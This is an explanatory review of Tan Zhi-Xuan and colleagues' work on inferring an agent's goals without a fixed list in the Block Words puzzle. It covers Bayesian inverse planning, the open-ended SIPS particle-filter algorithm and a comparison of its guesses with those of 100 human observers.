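# Open-Ended Goal Inference: Tan Zhi Xuan and Colleagues' "Infinite Ends from Finite Samples"

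## Inferring a goal from a fixed list, and what happens when the list grows

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. People do this constantly, as when they see a friend walk to the kitchen and suppose that the friend wants a snack or tea. Computer models of this ability have mostly started from a short list of possible goals and estimated how probable each one is. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Gloria Kang, Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum, all of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ask how an observer can infer goals without being given a list. They propose that people guess a few goals from cues in the scene and then keep the ones that make the actions look sensible.

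The "look sensible" half of that answer comes from about fifteen years of earlier work in which researchers fixed the list in advance.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Suppose an observer has a list of goals and watches an agent act. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal in the light of the actions:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

P(goal) is the prior, or how probable the goal was before the agent moved. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every goal on the list, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

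The likelihood is hard to specify because nobody has statistics on how people with every possible goal behave in every possible situation. Bayesian inverse planning instead assumes that the agent plans roughly rationally, uses a planner to compute what the agent would do for each goal, and scores each goal by how well the observed actions fit. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision, which researchers often describe as graphics run backwards.

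"Roughly rationally" needs a number, and the usual choice is a rule of this form:

P(action) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here an action's cost is the estimated cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal that begins with that action, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. If two actions have costs of 4 and 6 and β = 1, their weights are exp(−4) ≈ 0.0183 and exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025, so the agent picks the better action with a probability of about 0.88. That probability rises above 0.999 with β = 4 and falls to 0.62 with β = 0.25. Only the difference between the costs matters, so costs of 40 and 42 would also give 0.88 with β = 1.

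An observer who considers goals A and B equally probable sees an action that has a lower cost than the alternative if the goal is A (4 against 6) and a higher cost if the goal is B (6 against 4). This action raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second one like it raises it to 0.98. If the observer had initially considered B three times as probable as A, the first action would raise the probability of A only to 0.71.

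### Block Words and its model of an agent

The 2024 paper studies this in Block Words, a variant of a classic planning puzzle called Blocksworld. Lettered blocks stand on a table, some in towers. The agent tries to build a tower that spells a word from top to bottom, moving one block at a time and taking only the top block of a tower. The observer sees every block and every move, and must guess the word. In the 2024 version, the word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell.

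The rules make some moves hard to interpret. A letter the agent needs may sit under other blocks, and the moves that uncover it add nothing to the word. Other moves are informative because they make little sense under certain goals. If the agent covers a letter that some word needs next, it would have to undo that move to spell the word. This raises the path cost, so the action rule makes the move improbable for an agent spelling that word.

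In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the agent has a goal and updates its plan at each step based on the goal, the previous plan and the current layout of the blocks. The plan and the layout determine the probability of each action by the rule above, and the action taken produces the next layout. The observer sees the layouts and actions but not the goal or the plan.

Computing exact path costs would require solving the whole puzzle for every goal, so the model uses estimates. At each step, a search procedure refines the previous step's cost estimates and stops after a fixed number of iterations. In the paper's terms, this makes the agent a boundedly rational planner, who aims at the goal but does only a limited amount of thinking per move.

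### Studies with a fixed list

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on short animations of a dot moving through a maze (Baker 2012, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*). In the first experiment, 16 people watched the dot move on a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, A, B and C. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was.

Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated goal B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. When the wall had no gap, the same path did not lower their rating of B. Inverse planning predicts this difference because the likelihood of a path depends on what else the agent could have done.

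The best inverse-planning model, in which the dot could change its goal, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, but a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96. An inverse-planning model with one unchanging goal reached only 0.82. Most of the difference between the best model and the crude rule comes from a small set of trials in which the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier path was not. People did use the whole path on those trials, so I think they are stronger evidence for inverse planning than the 0.97 correlation.

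Baker and colleagues knew that three marked goals left out part of the problem. They wrote that this kind of inference requires searching "a potentially very large space of possible mental state interpretations".

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner approached the problem from computer science in two papers, published in 2009 and 2010. They used off-the-shelf planning software to find plans for each goal on a list, and treated longer plans as exponentially less probable. Block Words began as one of their test problems. Their method assumes that the agent can always reach the goal, so it works poorly when the agent has made an irreversible mistake.

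*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about failure of that sort, and it introduced Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). SIPS models an agent that draws a random search budget, plans until the budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. In one maze, where each key opens a single door, such an agent mistakenly uses its first key to get closer to a blue gem without noticing that it needs two other keys. SIPS still infers that the blue gem is the goal. It also saves computation by extending a hypothetical plan only when the agent has taken more steps than the plan covers.

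The researchers compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent is pursuing and, in this version, computes a complete policy for every goal in advance. They ran a standard form and an "oracle" form that was given the agent's path beforehand, which no real observer has. The table shows the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal highest at the three-quarter mark, and the average computing time per step.

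| Domain | Goals | SIPS | Standard | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 (2.55 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.86 (0.12 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.01 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 (4.15 s) | 0.56 (63.6 s) | 0.96 (2.12 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 (28.0 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.00 s) |

In Taxi, a tiny world of 125 states, the standard method was faster than SIPS and, late in the path, more accurate. In the other three domains, SIPS was far more accurate and between about 15 and 180 times faster. That gain is large, but the baseline was weak. The standard method scored 0.33 with three goals and 0.05 with twenty, which is what random guessing would give. The oracle, which unlike SIPS saw the path in advance, is a more informative comparison. At this stage it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did in all four domains,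 though usually not by much.

SIPS also matched human judgments more closely. In a pilot with eight people and ten paths, its inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the oracle. The authors attribute the gap to where each model puts randomness. Inverse reinforcement learning puts it in the choice of action, so an agent who turns back may have done so by mistake, whereas SIPS puts it in the planning, which makes turning back evidence of a different plan. The 2024 model, however, returns to random action choice and makes the planning deterministic, while keeping the limited budget.

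*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary and colleagues, 2021) also gave the observer of Block Words a fixed set of words.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran SIPS with ten particles per goal. Each particle is one candidate goal held in memory with a weight. A list of five words therefore takes 50 particles, and a list of 800 would take 8,000 at the same rate. SIPS also has an optional step that brings back goals it has dropped, which involves measuring how far the current state is from every goal on the list. The researchers named the restriction to "only finite sets of goals" as the first limitation of their 2020 work.

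### When the list grows

The computation needed to score every goal exactly with a bounded planner grows as G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B the planning budget per step and T the number of steps. Observers in earlier Block Words tasks had 5 to 20 candidate words. With a budget of 100 and 12 steps, scoring 5 words takes up to 6,000 search iterations, and scoring 20 takes up to 24,000. But 9 to 11 blocks can spell roughly 150 to 800 English words, and scoring 800 words takes up to 960,000 iterations.

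A computer can simulate 800 planners side by side, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran exact inference over every word as a comparison model. A person watching blocks move is much less likely to reason this way.

Block Words is also an easy case because the possible goals can be looked up in a dictionary. Nine different letters make 623,448 strings of three to eight letters, but only hundreds of these are English words. There is no comparable list for everyday goals, such as the reasons a friend might walk into a kitchen.

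In a 2013 paper on the speed of goal inference, Mark Blokpoel and colleagues studied intractability, which in practice means computing time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) compares two procedures at an input size of 50. The one whose time grows as n² finishes in 25 milliseconds, while the one whose time grows as 2ⁿ needs 130,312 days.

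According to Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, the maze models are tractable only because they are so specific. Real people often pursue several goals at once, like a hungry boy who also wants something sweet, and a model that allows for this is intractable in general because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. If an agent may or may not be pursuing each of ten goals, there are 1,024 combinations, and with thirty goals there are more than a billion. Each combination is another entry in G, so inference can still take too long even if its running time is only proportional to the size of G.

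Blokpoel and colleagues then asked which restrictions would make the problem manageable. Few observed actions, few available actions and few simultaneous goals are not enough, even together. Nor does it help to replace the limit on simultaneous goals with a limit on how many values each goal can take. Two combinations do work:

- few simultaneous goals, with few possible values for each
- few possible values for each goal, with behaviour so unambiguous that one explanation is highly probable

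Both require a short list of possible values for each goal. Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known social or cultural process that would supply one. They suggest that some other mental process might pick out the relevant goals, but say it would have to solve the notoriously hard problem of relevance.

Blokpoel has two objections to the reply that people approximate. Approximating the most probable explanation is itself intractable in general, and anyone who appeals to an approximation must specify it, because the approximation is then the real theory of what people do. "Infinite Ends from Finite Samples" does specify an explicit algorithm, though it is not guaranteed to be accurate in every setting. The paper's hypothesis is that in familiar settings people know which subgoals tend to go together, and that this knowledge narrows the goals they have to consider.

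An observer without a list must think of candidate goals and score how well each one explains the actions. Inverse planning does the scoring, and bounded planners greatly reduced the computation this takes. But a faster planner doesn't help an observer who never thinks of the right word. The 2024 algorithm addresses that problem by proposing a handful of words from the letters already stacked and filtering them with inverse planning.

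## The algorithm: propose goals, weigh them, discard the poor ones

The 2024 algorithm, open-ended SIPS, starts with no particles, unlike the version of SIPS that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2020. After each action, it proposes a few new goals, scores them by inverse planning, adds them to its existing candidates, and cuts the pool back to a fixed size N. The researchers tried sizes from 2 to 50.

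### Particle filters

Both versions are particle filters, also called sequential Monte Carlo methods. A particle filter tracks something hidden, such as an agent's goal, by keeping a set of guesses, called particles, and applying Bayes' rule only to those. When new evidence arrives, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of that evidence if the guess were true. A particle's share of the total weight is its estimated probability.

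After several rounds, a few particles usually hold nearly all the weight, and computation on the others is wasted. The textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) describes the standard remedy, resampling, which discards particles with negligible weights and copies those with large ones. In *State Estimation* (2026), the filter makes N random draws from the old collection, picking each particle with probability proportional to its weight. A particle with half the total weight gets about half the draws, while one with a hundredth usually gets none if N is small.

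The copies reduce the variety of the collection, a side effect that *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) also notes. When a filter tracks a moving object, some of the variety returns because each copy moves to a slightly different position at the next step. In the Block Words model, however, the agent's goal never changes, so two copies of "pink" stay "pink", and a word that has dropped out cannot come back. Some particle filters therefore include a step called rejuvenation, which alters the collection to restore variety. Open-ended SIPS does this by proposing new goals.

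### One step of open-ended SIPS

After each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws N new goals from the proposal, Q, a fast procedure that suggests words from the current layout and the latest action.
2. For each new goal, it simulates the agent's planning from the first step up to the present.
3. It gives each new goal an importance weight, which reflects all the actions so far.
4. For each older candidate, it updates the simulated plan by one step and multiplies the weight by the probability of the latest action.
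5. It resamples the whole pool, old and new, down to N particles.
6. It merges particles that have the same goal and adds up their weights.

The algorithm returns at most N goals with their weights. Merging particles that have the same goal loses no information because planning is deterministic in the 2024 model, so those particles also have the same simulated plan.

The importance weight in the third step is a fraction:

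weight = P(goal, plans, layouts, actions) / Q(goal | current layout, latest action)

The numerator measures how well the goal accounts for everything the observer has seen. In Block Words, it simplifies to the word's prior times the likelihood of the actions so far.

The denominator corrects for the proposal suggesting some words more often than others. Suppose "pink" and "wink" have the same prior and explain the actions equally well, but Q suggests "pink" with probability 0.4 and "wink" with probability 0.1. In 100 draws, "pink" comes up about 40 times and "wink" about 10 times. Without the correction, "pink" would get four times as much total weight as "wink" only because Q suggests it more often. Dividing by Q multiplies the weight of each "pink" by 2.5 and each "wink" by 10, so both words end up with a total of about 100.

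The division is especially important because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the proposal and the prior from the same word frequencies. Without it, a common word would be favored twice, once because it is likely to be proposed and once because its prior is high.

### The "pink" example

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an observer who sees an agent put i on top of a tower that reads "nk". The tower now reads "ink", and the observer thinks of "pink". Then the agent stacks t on p. The letters "ink" suggest "pink" as strongly as before, but an agent spelling "pink" would need p next and would have to take t off it first.

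The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose there is also a w block with t on top of it, so moving t helps spell "wink". The algorithm holds two particles, "pink" and "wink", each with a weight of 0.5. Stacking t on p has a likelihood of 0.05 under "pink" and 0.40 under "wink".

| Candidate | Old weight | Likelihood of the move | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pink" | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
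| "wink" | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.89 |

If the algorithm now resamples two particles and ignores new proposals, each draw picks "wink" with probability 0.89. The probability that both draws pick "wink" is about 0.79, so "pink" survives with probability of about 0.21. The algorithm therefore usually discards a candidate after one odd move but sometimes keeps it, which helps if the agent has made a mistake. With more particles, it discards candidates more slowly. With ten draws and the same probabilities for each draw, "pink" would survive with probability of about 0.69.

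The full algorithm can also propose "pink" again, because the tower still reads "ink". The algorithm then replays the agent's planning from the first move, so the new particle's weight includes the same factor of 0.05 for stacking t on p.

### The cost of replaying the past

Each new goal proposed at step t requires t steps of simulated planning. Over T steps, the new goals require N × T(T + 1)/2 steps of simulation, which is 78 per particle for 12 actions and 300 for 24. The worst-case running time is therefore quadratic in T, so doubling the number of actions roughly quadruples the work.

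For short sequences, this still takes much less computation than scoring every word. With two particles, 12 actions and a planning budget of 100, the new goals take up to 15,600 search iterations and the older candidates up to 2,200, while exact inference over 800 words takes 960,000.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the running time is closer to linear in practice, because the algorithm can reuse likelihoods it has already computed. They also mention a variant that guarantees linear time by forgetting earlier observations. This is a drawback in cases like the one above, because once the algorithm has discarded the observation that the agent put t on p, it can't use it to mark down "pink" when the word comes up again.

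### Completing a partial word

The proposal takes a subgoal the agent has achieved and fills in the rest of the goal using knowledge of which subgoals go together. Someone who has boiled a kettle may well be making tea. In Block Words, the subgoals are strings of letters, and an agent who puts n on g may be spelling "song".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues implement this with a character-level 5-gram model, a table of statistics about which letters occur together in short runs. Given part of a word, the model uses these statistics to add letters at random until the word is complete. The agent builds upwards and the word reads downwards, so a partial tower is normally the end of a word and the model has to supply the beginning. Sampling takes essentially the same time however many words are possible, because it doesn't require searching a long list.

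The researchers made two adjustments to fit people's guesses better. They flattened the word frequencies, so that common words dominate less than in ordinary text. The best setting was a "temperature" of 4. Under the usual definition, this means taking the fourth root of each frequency, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another counts only 10 times as much. They also added a 5% chance of stopping after each letter, because long words are harder to think of.

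### Choosing which tower to complete

A letter model can complete any tower on the table, so the proposal also needs a rule for choosing one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared four:

- ANY-TOWER picks a tower at random, favouring those that look like part of a word according to the letter model.
- LAST-TOWER picks the tower on which the agent has just put a block. If that tower doesn't look enough like part of a word, or the agent hasn't just stacked anything, it falls back on ANY-TOWER.
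- NEXT-TOWER assumes that the agent moved a block to reach one underneath it. It tries adding each block of the tower that the agent last took apart to the other towers, and completes a promising combination. If there is none, it too falls back on ANY-TOWER.
- LAST-AND-NEXT starts with LAST-TOWER, but falls back on NEXT-TOWER.

LAST-TOWER chooses by a random draw. It compares the letter model's probability for the tower with the probability of a random tower of the same height. If the tower is four times as probable as the random one, LAST-TOWER completes it 80% of the time.

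The example with t, p and w shows why the combined rule might help. The agent has just stacked t on p, and "tp" is a poor ending for an English word. LAST-AND-NEXT can then take the w that the agent uncovered and add it to "ink" to propose "wink".

The researchers scored each rule by intersection over union (IoU), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the resulting probabilities match people's guesses. The last column gives the scores for the proposal alone, without inverse planning.

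| Rule | Open-ended SIPS, N = 2 | Open-ended SIPS, N = 50 | Proposal only, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANY-TOWER | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.211 |
| LAST-TOWER | 0.348 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| NEXT-TOWER | 0.302 | 0.329 | 0.226 |
| LAST-AND-NEXT | 0.354 | 0.341 | 0.303 |

Most of the benefit comes from looking at the latest tower. ANY-TOWER and NEXT-TOWER do poorly, although LAST-TOWER is described as weak at one point in the appendix text. The researchers adopted LAST-AND-NEXT, but the evidence for choosing it over the simpler LAST-TOWER is weak. It has the highest score with two particles, but leads LAST-TOWER by only 0.006, and with 50 particles LAST-TOWER is slightly ahead.

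Inverse planning partly makes up for a poor proposal. With two particles, it raises the score by 0.083 for ANY-TOWER and by 0.051 for LAST-AND-NEXT. Using more particles also helps weak rules. The gap in score between the best and worst rules shrinks from 0.060 with two particles to 0.025 with 50.

Relying on the latest tower can also mislead. In one test, where the word was "drains", the agent put n on s and later stacked a block on p. The proposal on its own switched to words ending in p, such as "trip" and "nap". Open-ended SIPS still favoured "trains", "drains" and "brains", which also fit the earlier move.

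### When Q is easy to sample but hard to compute

To compute an importance weight, the algorithm needs Q, the exact probability that the proposal would suggest a given word. Q is awkward to compute because the proposal first picks a tower at random and then completes it, so it can reach the same word by several routes. "Wink" might come from completing "ink", or from first putting the uncovered w on "ink". Computing Q exactly means adding up the word's probability under every such route, weighted by the chance of taking that route.

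Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead use the probability of the word given the tower that the proposal picked, which the letter model gives directly. Any single value may be wrong, but the errors are meant to cancel out on average. Because the weight divides by Q, they have to cancel out for 1/Q. The method comes from *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2022), which showed how to replace an exact probability with a random estimate.

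Suppose the proposal picks one of two towers with equal probability, and the letter model produces "wink" with probability 0.4 from the first and 0.1 from the second. The true value of Q is then 0.25, so the correct multiplier is 1/0.25 = 4. Among the draws that produce "wink", 80% come from the first tower, where the algorithm uses a multiplier of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and 20% come from the second, where it uses 1/0.1 = 10. The average is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, as required. However, this adds noise, because the same word can get a weight four times as large in one draw as in another.

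The average is correct only if every tower that the proposal might pick could lead to the word. If the second tower could never produce "wink", Q would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the correct multiplier would be 5, but the algorithm would always use 2.5. Lew and colleagues assume that such mismatches don't occur, though they say the assumption can be relaxed somewhat.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state that their substitute has the required property. In Block Words, however, a tower that ends in p cannot grow into "wink". As described, the substitute would give a word too little weight whenever the proposal might have picked a tower that cannot lead to it. This would bias the results towards words that complete the towers the proposal favours, usually the most recent ones. It is unclear how much this affects the published scores.

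### How the procedure fails

A goal that the algorithm never proposes gets no probability, however well it would explain the actions, because there is no particle to weight. Suppose the proposal suggests the true word with probability 0.01 at each draw. Two particles over ten steps give 20 draws, and all of them miss the word about 82% of the time. With 50 particles there are 500 draws, and the chance of missing it falls below 1%. When the word does come up, dividing by its proposal probability of 0.01 gives it a large weight, so the average over many two-particle runs can be right even though most of them leave the word out.

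This happened in a test where the word was "chump" and the researchers had chosen the moves to make "jump" and "hump" look likely. By step 10 of 12, exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability despite its low prior. Open-ended SIPS with two particles mostly missed it until the last step. Exact inference can overcome a low prior as it sees more moves, but open-ended SIPS may never consider a word that has a low probability under Q.

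Small collections also give noisy answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the true word varied between runs:

| Particles | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.178 | 0.049 |

With two particles, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a single run gives a poor estimate of the true word's probability. Going from 2 to 50 particles divides the standard deviation by about 4.4, close to the factor of 5 expected from 25 times as many independent samples. The average barely changes, so extra particles make the answer steadier but not more accurate on average.

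A misleading early cue can have a lasting influence. A candidate stays in memory until resampling discards it, and moves that are about equally probable under every candidate do little to remove it. In a test where the word was "mother", the first moves suggested "tom", "atom" and "custom". At step 8, open-ended SIPS with two particles still gave "atom" and "custom" high weights, while the proposal alone, which keeps no earlier guesses, had switched to words such as "her" and "other". Larger collections of particles tend to recover sooner because they bring in more new candidates at every step. But exact inference also had "tom", "atom" and "custom" among its five leading words at step 8, so some of this persistence was reasonable given the moves.

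## Testing the algorithm against people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked 100 people to play the observer in Block Words and measured how closely three models reproduced their guesses. The models were open-ended SIPS; exact inference, which scores every English word the blocks can spell; and a proposal-only baseline, which proposes words from the stacked letters without checking them against the agent's moves. If people guess from cues and then check their guesses, open-ended SIPS should match them better than the other two models.

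### The experiment

The researchers recruited fluent English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person watched 8 of 16 scenarios, and 50 people saw each one. Each scenario was an animation that paused every few moves. At each pause, people typed as many guesses as they liked and deleted earlier ones that no longer seemed likely. The interface accepted words of three to eight letters made from the available blocks but didn't offer a list of words to choose from.

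The 16 scenarios fell into four conditions:

- Bottom-Up Friendly: the agent stacks the word more or less in order, so completing a partial word is enough.
- Irrational Alternatives: some words fit the letters but make no sense given the moves, as in the "pink" example.
- Garden Paths: the first moves suggest a plausible but wrong word.
- Uncommon Words: the goals are "aft", "chump", "wizard" and "banish", which people may not think of.

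The researchers paid a bonus of $0.10/n for a list of n guesses that included the right word. Someone who listed only the right word earned 10 cents, and someone who listed it among four guesses earned 2.5 cents. This rewards short lists. A person who gives "take" a 60% chance and "make" 40% can expect 6 cents from listing "take" alone but only 5 cents from listing both. A short list is therefore weak evidence that someone has thought of only a few words.

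The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 responses, more than a fifth, because people had not followed the instructions. In 36, the person never updated the guesses, and in 139 the person added guesses but never removed any. The exclusions may favour open-ended SIPS, because people who never drop a guess behave least like an algorithm that discards poor candidates. But some of these people may not have bothered to delete words they had ruled out.

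### Measuring similarity

To compare people with models, the researchers gave each of a person's n guesses a probability of 1/n and averaged across people. They then computed intersection over union (IoU) by summing the smaller of the human and model probabilities for each word and dividing by the sum of the larger ones.

Suppose a person gives "make" and "take" a probability of 0.5 each, and a model gives "take" a probability of 1. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0 for "make" and 0.5 for "take", which add up to 0.5. The larger is 0.5 for "make" and 1 for "take", which add up to 1.5. The IoU is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33.

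Most studies of this kind use correlation, which can overstate how well a model matches people when there are hundreds of possible words. If the blocks in this example could spell 500 words, the correlation would be about 0.71, largely because the person and the model both assign zero probability to 498 of them.

### Results by condition

Open-ended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for the proposal alone. The ranges here and in the table cover different numbers of particles.

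| Condition | People vs. people | Exact inference | Open-ended SIPS, N = 2 | Open-ended SIPS, N = 5 to 50 | Proposal only, N = 2 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 0.439 | 0.309 | 0.354 | 0.336–0.342 | 0.303–0.318 |
| Bottom-Up Friendly | 0.508 | 0.332 | 0.365 | 0.344–0.359 | 0.336–0.349 |
| Irrational Alternatives | 0.456 | 0.314 | 0.392 | 0.361–0.377 | 0.328–0.339 |
| Garden Paths | 0.386 | 0.271 | 0.304 | 0.288–0.298 | 0.258–0.279 |
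| Uncommon Words | 0.428 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.339–0.355 | 0.295–0.319 |

The algorithm matched people best with two particles in every condition. The researchers ran this version 100 times per scenario, so its average resembles that of 100 observers who each hold at most two words in mind.

The pattern across conditions also fits the hypothesis. With two particles, checking guesses against the moves raises the score by 0.062 in Irrational Alternatives, which the researchers designed to make checking matter most, and by 0.029 in Bottom-Up Friendly, where it should matter least.

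To compare people with each other, the researchers repeatedly split the participants in half and compared the two halves' average guesses, which gave a result of 0.44. A perfect model would probably score higher, because the models had to match the average of the whole sample, which is less noisy than the average of half.

### "Stake", "mother" and "chump"

The "stake" scenario, from Irrational Alternatives, separates models that check guesses from those that don't. At step 10, the agent puts m on f. An agent spelling "make" would have to pick m up again, and one spelling "fake" would have to uncover f, so "take" becomes the better guess. It was the top guess for people and for both inverse-planning models, but the proposal alone still favoured "make". The IoU at this pause was 0.50 for open-ended SIPS, 0.42 for exact inference and 0.17 for the proposal alone. At the last pause, people favoured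 "stake", but all three models still ranked "take" and "mistake" above it. Exact inference matched people better than open-ended SIPS did at that pause (0.46 against 0.36).

"Mother" is a garden path, a scenario that tests whether people hold on to earlier guesses. At step 8, people's three leading guesses still included "atom" and "custom", along with "her". Open-ended SIPS with two particles scored 0.43, compared with 0.23 for the proposal alone and 0.25 for exact inference. The researchers had intended garden paths to produce mistakes that exact reasoning would avoid, but exact inference favoured the same misleading words. The scenario is therefore better evidence that people keep old guesses than that they depart from exact inference.

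The "chump" scenario shows the difference between scoring every word and having to think of the word first. Most people did not think of "chump" until the last step, which is about when open-ended SIPS with two particles found it. At step 10, when exact inference already gave the word a substantial probability, open-ended SIPS scored 0.36 and exact inference scored 0.29.

All three models sometimes failed to match people's guesses. At step 8 of the "drains" scenario, people's top five guesses were "bins", "pins", "pans", "tans" and "tins", while open-ended SIPS and exact inference favoured longer words such as "trains" and "drains". Their agreement with people's guesses was 0.15 and 0.13 respectively, compared with 0.48 between the two halves of the participants.

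### Disagreement and the number of guesses

People who watched the same moves gave different answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much each model's answers varied between runs, and open-ended SIPS with two particles came closest to matching the variation among people. The proposal alone varied less, and exact inference did not vary at all. Exact inference also tracks hundreds of words throughout, far more than anyone typed. The proposal alone was worse than open-ended SIPS at narrowing its guesses as the moves accumulated.

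Participants may have disagreed for reasons other than random sampling. Seventeen played word games daily and 20 almost never did, so they probably differed in which words came to mind. Every run of the model uses the same word frequencies, so its results vary only because of sampling. Exact inference would also produce varied results if each simulated person had a different vocabulary. The bonus for short lists may also have reduced the number of words people typed.

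### Accuracy and running time

Accuracy here means the average probability a method gives to the true word. It is low for every method, partly because many words still fit the early moves. People scored 0.139.

The researchers timed the models on a laptop, using two versions of the simulated planner. The faster one uses a simple breadth-first search and updates the plan every two moves. The slower one uses A*, a search guided by estimates of the distance to the goal, and updates the plan after every move.

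| Method | Planner | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | Faster | 0.153 | 0 | 7.31 s |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 2 | Faster | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.08 s |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 20 | Faster | 0.173 | 0.069 | 0.44 s |
| Exact inference | Slower | 0.186 | 0 | 37.95 s |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 2 | Slower | 0.186 | 0.225 | 0.32 s |
| Open-ended SIPS, N = 20 | Slower | 0.204 | 0.080 | 2.14 s |
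| Proposal only, N = 2 | None | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.0004 s |

Open-ended SIPS is about 90 times faster than exact inference when it uses two particles and the faster planner. With twenty particles, it gives much steadier answers and still takes less than half a second.

The lead in accuracy is less certain than the lead in speed. In the runs that the researchers compared with people, the two-particle version scored 0.153, the same as exact inference, though versions with more particles still did better, at 0.163 to 0.183. In *Research Statement*, Xuan (2024) claims only that open-ended SIPS "matches the accuracy" of exact inference.

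### Why an approximation might score higher

It is odd for an approximation to beat the calculation it approximates. The researchers do not explain it, so what follows is inference.

One likely reason is that this measure of accuracy rewards overconfidence. Suppose the correct probabilities of three words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A method that reports these probabilities gives the true word an average of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Putting all the probability on the first word raises that average to 0.5, even though the first word is wrong half the time. Exact inference spreads some probability over hundreds of words, while open-ended SIPS leaves out any word the proposal never suggests, which raises the probabilities of the remaining words.

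The simulated agent may also be a poor model of the moves in these scenarios, which the researchers designed by hand. If so, the latest tower could be a useful clue that the planner's rough cost estimates miss. The slower planner gives some support to this idea, since it raises exact inference's score by 0.033 and the two-particle version's by only 0.009, which removes the difference between them. However, the 20-particle version's lead over exact inference hardly changes.

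Small samples alone can't explain this. If the proposal could suggest every word and the weights were correct, accuracy should approach that of exact inference as the number of particles grows. With 50 particles and the faster planner, accuracy is still 0.178, compared with 0.153 for exact inference. This suggests a persistent bias towards the words the proposal favours, which the possible error in the importance weights would also produce.

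### When checking guesses pays

Checking a guess takes effort, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each sample from the expected reward. They varied this penalty from about a millionth to a hundredth of the reward. Open-ended SIPS did better than exact inference on this measure because it considers far fewer words.

Whether checking is better than using the proposal alone depends on how much effort it takes. In the table above, checking two particles with the faster planner raises accuracy from 0.145 to 0.177. As a rough estimate, checking is therefore worthwhile if avoiding the extra effort is worth less than about 3% of the reward for a correct answer, or about 0.3 cents for a 10-cent reward.

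The researchers found that checking guesses is worthwhile over a large range of effort levels. They also argue that people find it worthwhile, because people's accuracy in Irrational Alternatives was 0.179, higher than every version of the proposal-only baseline, which reached at most 0.159. But in Garden Paths people scored 0.112 and the baseline at least 0.138, and over all 16 scenarios people's 0.139 falls within the baseline's range of 0.132 to 0.141. So there is good evidence that people check their guesses, but much weaker evidence that checking was worth the effort over the whole game.

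### How strong the evidence is

Open-ended SIPS with two particles leads exact inference in IoU by only 0.045 and the best proposal-only version by only 0.036. The researchers report that it also leads on three other measures of similarity, but this holds consistently only with two particles. With five, its correlation with people is 0.761, slightly below the 0.768 of exact inference. With 50, its total variation distance is 0.482, slightly worse than the 0.475 of the proposal alone.

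The researchers also chose the models' settings to fit the same human guesses they used to score the models. Some of these settings affect the scores more than the choice of algorithm does. In one comparison, using ordinary word frequencies instead of flattened ones lowers the score of open-ended SIPS from 0.348 to 0.206 and that of exact inference from 0.309 to 0.194. Open-ended SIPS's lead over exact inference also depends on the proposal. With two particles and the ANY-TOWER rule, which completes any promising tower, it scores 0.294, below exact inference.

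However, part of the fitting procedure should help exact inference, the rival to open-ended SIPS. The researchers first fitted the model of the agent using exact inference, then kept those settings while fitting the proposal and the number of particles. Giving exact inference five times the planning budget raises its score only to 0.317, below the 0.336 that open-ended SIPS gets with its worst number of particles. A test on new scenarios with all the settings fixed would be more convincing.

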